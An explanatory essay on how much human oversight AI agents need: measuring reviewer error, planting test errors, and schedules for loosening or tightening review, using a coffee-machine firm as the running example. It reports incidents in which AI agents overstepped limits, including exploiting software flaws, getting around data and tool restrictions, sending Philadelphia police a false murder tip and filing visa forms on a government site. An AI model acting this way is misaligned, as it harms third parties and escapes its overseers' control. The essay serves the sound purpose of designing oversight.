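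To check whether rejections are right, the firm can have a second employee decide the rejected claims again, mixed with some approved ones, without seeing the first employee's decisions. If most of the rejections were wrong, the harm of annoying honest customers may outweigh the money the review saves.

This share is easy to misread because it leaves out the bad claims that reviewers approved. At the assumed error rate of 2%, the firm gets about 48 bad refunds a month. A reviewer who rejects four claims and is right each time scores 100%, while one who rejects 50 and is right about 36 of them scores 72% but stops nine times as many bad payments. A low share can also be acceptable if a wrong rejection does little harm, as with auto mode's mistaken blocks.

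### Harm, delay and workload

Complaints, corrections and bank records can reveal mistakes that got past the checks. But complaints undercount overpayments, because customers seldom report them. A manager who relied on complaints might decide the refund checks were too strict and loosen them, even if overpayments caused most of the firm's losses.

The amount of harm a deployer finds also depends on how thoroughly it searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found its fourth hacking incident while assembling records to share with METR. The count rose from three to four because Anthropic examined more records, not because its models had become worse. Deployers should therefore record how many cases they examined as well as how many problems they found.

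Anthropic's wider search found the same four incidents. This was a useful test of the search because the incidents were already known, as planted errors would be. But all four were serious, so finding them couldn't show that the search would also notice smaller problems.

Time to detection is how long it takes someone to notice a mistake. The firm should compare it with the time before the damage becomes permanent. Noticing after three days is soon enough for a wrong invoice heading but too late for a refund that goes out the same evening.

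The average time to detection leaves out mistakes that nobody has found yet, so it can look good even when detection is poor. If the firm has found five mistakes after two days each and then discovers a sixth that is 60 days old, the average jumps from 2 days to almost 12. Planted errors avoid this problem because the firm knows when it planted each one and can count those still undetected.

Workload is the easiest signal to collect. Reviewing 80 refunds at four minutes each takes more than five hours, so an employee who has only two hours must either hurry or leave some waiting. But shorter reviews may also mean that the claims have become easier or the software has improved. A light workload can also be a bad sign, because the agent may be failing to pass on unusual claims. If reviews get shorter and employees still catch as many planted errors, the firm has little reason to worry.

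### Too light, too heavy or the wrong kind

The firm can learn more from several signals together than from any one of them.

| What the firm finds | Likely problem | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch most planted errors, but harm turns up in claims nobody reviewed | Oversight is too light | Review more claims or improve the flags |
| The queue grows, reviews get shorter and reviewers miss fakes they used to catch | Oversight is too heavy | Review fewer claims and lower the payment limit on the rest |
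| Reviewers have enough time but keep missing the same kind of fake | Oversight is of the wrong kind | Give reviewers different information or add another check |
| Reviewers find real errors, but only after the damage is permanent | Oversight is of the wrong kind | Check before the action or delay it |

The firm can check whether reviewers lacked time or were using the wrong kind of check by putting the missed claims back among others and letting reviewers take as long as they like. If they now catch the errors, they needed more time or fewer claims. If they still miss them, more review of the same kind won't help. For instance, a reviewer can't tell from a photograph that a cracked grinder belongs to somebody else, however long they study it, so the firm might need to ask for the serial number.

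### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a case in which several of these signals would not have helped. It covers four kinds of behaviour on real websites and servers: running commands through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

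According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. On 18 July the model used a form for tips about unsolved murders to send Philadelphia police an invented message about seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave none. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone.

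The tip ended up in the site's spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. The police said there was a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, and called the delay unacceptable.

Most of the cases in Anthropic's report came from a review of the company's records that began in July, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. The review began with cybersecurity tests and later widened to other work where the models had internet access. Even then, Anthropic looked for severe incidents before milder ones. This order was reasonable, but it meant a false tip could go unexamined for weeks while Anthropic concentrated on hacking.

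Waiting for harm to surface would not have revealed the gap sooner, because the tip sat unread in a spam folder. The test was automated, so there were probably no human rejections to examine and no overworked reviewers. Time to detection was very long, but nobody could calculate it until someone found the tip.

A planted test could have revealed the gap before the model reached a real website. Anthropic could have built a practice page with a realistic police form, then checked whether the model submitted it and whether anyone received an alert. But someone would have had to think of forms, and the people who wrote the instructions thought of logins and purchases, so they might have planted only those.

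A reviewer with a daily list of every form the models submitted to outside websites could have noticed a police website without predicting that a model would send a false murder tip. If the list was too long to read, software could have picked out the government sites. This check would probably have found the tip soonest, but only after the model had sent it.

Earlier forms might have given a warning too. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August, after practice environments failed to load. If someone had noticed the May applications promptly, Anthropic would have had a reason to restrict forms about two months before the tip. Noticing the tip promptly might have prevented the August applications.

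Anthropic has since built software to block such cases and tested it on the ones in the report, and it blocked them all. This is encouraging but weak evidence of how the software will handle new cases, because the developers already knew the ones in the test. Rijo points out that the report omits the number of incidents, the number of records Anthropic reviewed and the share of runs with a problem. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can work out how often the models behave this way or whether they are improving.

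### Utah's prescribing pilot

Some deployers start with close oversight and loosen it as the agent builds up a record. For example, in October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for topical acne treatments (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient receives it, reviews the next 400 afterwards, and then checks a weekly sample.

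If the physicians find no errors and would have noticed any that occurred, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3% after 100 prescriptions and 0.6% after 500. The table gives the chance of finding no errors at different true error rates.

| True error rate | No errors in 100 | No errors in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.6% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |

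A system that got one prescription in 100 wrong would therefore have a good chance of passing the first stage but would almost certainly make an error by the end of the second. Even after 500 prescriptions without an error, the system could still get about 60 wrong among the next 10,000 patients. Those 500 would also be very weak evidence against a dangerous mistake that happened once in several thousand cases.

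These figures apply to the prescriptions the AI proposed, not to those the patients received. If a physician corrects five of the first 100, every patient gets the right treatment but the AI's error rate is 5%. A record based only on harm to patients would miss those five errors and would seem to justify removing the physician who caught them.

A clean run is also much weaker evidence about unusual patients. Suppose 2% of patients have a condition that changes which treatment is safe. The first 100 patients would include about two of them, and the first 500 about ten. Even if the AI prescribed correctly for all ten, the upper bound on its error rate for such patients would be 26%. If it got one in five of them wrong on average, it would still have roughly a one in ten chance of treating all ten correctly.

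The weekly sample is mainly for noticing if the system gets worse. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate rose to 5%, they would have a 36% chance of finding no errors in the first week. They would need three weeks to have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the system issued 200 prescriptions a week, about 30 would have been wrong by then.

This may be acceptable for acne creams, because limiting the AI to these treatments also limits the harm it can do. The same record would not justify letting the AI prescribe stronger drugs. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions two other new pilots in the state, for prescription refills and pelvic floor care plans, and each will need its own record.

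### Rules for loosening and tightening

A deployer should set the number of cases and the acceptable number of errors before it starts counting. If the coffee-machine firm waited for any run of 100 clean refunds, even an agent with a 3% error rate would reach one after about 670 refunds on average, or just over eight days. In a fixed trial that includes every case, errors outside a lucky streak still count.

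The firm should loosen oversight only for the type of case it has tested, and only where it can tolerate the mistakes that might follow. It should also change one thing at a time. If it stopped approving refunds in advance and raised the payment limit in the same week, it couldn't tell which change had caused a rise in losses. The firm has to continue some random checks after it loosens oversight, or it won't be able to tell when to tighten it again.

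Tightening oversight should require less evidence than loosening it, because a delay is usually less damaging than serious harm. Donaldson expected managers to correct a misfit once results became bad enough, but an agent that can delete a database in seconds needs an earlier response. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that responds when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, so people can investigate while the agent is stopped.

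After the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It is sensible to make the return of access depend on the quality of the oversight rather than on a clean record, because a model without internet access won't submit false tips whether or not anyone has fixed the problem.

A firm can tighten oversight without adding more human review. A manager who reacts to one bad refund by requiring approval for all 80 a day may tire the reviewers and catch fewer bad claims. If the agent misread a clause about late claims, the firm can instead stop it from paying those claims until someone corrects the instruction. Small mistakes don't always call for a change, because an agent with an acceptable 2% error rate will still make some every month.

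### When a good record lapses

An error rate applies to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools, permissions and cases. A new model might make fewer mistakes overall but some that the old one never did. The firm can retest with less work by running both models on the same 6,000 invoices. If they disagree on 90 headings, a bookkeeper needs to check only those 90 to find out whether the new model does better, because on the rest both models are right or both are wrong.

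New tools can introduce new kinds of mistakes. If the invoice agent gained a web browser for looking up suppliers, it would start reading pages written by strangers, and a clean record on old invoices would not show whether it would follow instructions planted in those pages. Broader permissions can make existing mistakes more expensive. Raising the refund limit from $200 to $2,000 might not change the error rate, but it would make the largest possible loss ten times greater.

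Permissions may also need resetting when the form of oversight changes. Many Claude Code users who approved actions by hand had rules that let whole classes of command run without approval. Anthropic's auto mode drops the broadest of these rules when a user switches to it, because otherwise some of the most dangerous commands would bypass the classifier. Anthropic acknowledges its list of such rules is incomplete.

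The mix of cases can change without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the agent mishandles 0.5% of ordinary refund claims and 20% of unusual ones. If 2% of claims are unusual, its overall error rate is about 0.9%. If a faulty batch of grinders raises the unusual share to 25%, the overall rate rises to about 5.4%, even though the agent is no worse at either kind.

For the same reason, the firm should keep separate records for exceptions. A random audit of 300 refunds would include only about six exceptions in a normal month, so the firm should deliberately add more. It also needs to retest its oversight when reviewers leave or their software changes, because reviewers may then catch a different share of errors.

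### A schedule for the firm's three tasks

The coffee-machine firm could start with the following schedule. The error limits apply to mistakes that reviewers find, and are based on the assumption that bookkeepers notice 80% of wrong headings and employees notice 70% of bad refunds.

| | Recording invoices | Paying or declining refunds | Changing the live database |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | A bookkeeper checks a random 300 in the first month | An employee reviews every refund before payment | An engineer approves every change |
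| Loosen if | The bookkeeper finds no more than 8 errors | Employees find no more than 12 errors in 2,000 unflagged refunds | A clean record alone is never enough |
| Afterwards | A bookkeeper audits a random 100 a month | Employees review flagged refunds in advance and audit a random sample of the rest | An engineer still approves every change |
| Step back if | A monthly audit finds 5 or more errors | Two bad refunds have the same cause, total payments jump, or reviewers catch fewer than half the planted errors | An order goes missing, an unapproved command runs, or a test of the backup fails |
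| First response | Check every invoice of the affected kind | Hold payments of the affected kind | Withdraw the agent's access to the live database |

The limits for loosening oversight come from the break-even error rates, above which review saves more money than it costs. Reviewing every invoice pays above an error rate of 6.25%, and eight errors among 300 invoices put the upper bound on the true rate at about 6%. For refunds capped at $200, review pays above about 1.43%, and 12 errors among 2,000 refunds put the upper bound at about 1.39%. At about 60 unflagged refunds a day, the refund trial would take nearly five weeks.

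If the invoice error rate stayed at 2%, an audit would find five or more errors by chance about once every four years. If the rate rose to 10%, the first monthly audit would have about a 90% chance of setting off the trigger. The firm could make the trigger more sensitive, but bookkeepers would then spend more time on false alarms.

The firm should restart the trial for invoices or refunds whenever it changes the model, gives the agent a new tool or widens its permissions, unless a comparison on old cases shows that a smaller check is enough. It should also plant errors every month and have the engineers test a backup every quarter, even if nothing seems to have changed.

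The firm still requires approval for database changes because, at 150 a year, it would need more than 30 years to collect enough clean ones to justify stopping. The engineers could still reduce their work by finding a narrow type of change that software can check and reverse completely, such as adding an empty field that no other program uses. They would have to test the reversal as well as the change, and go back to approving each one if either failed.
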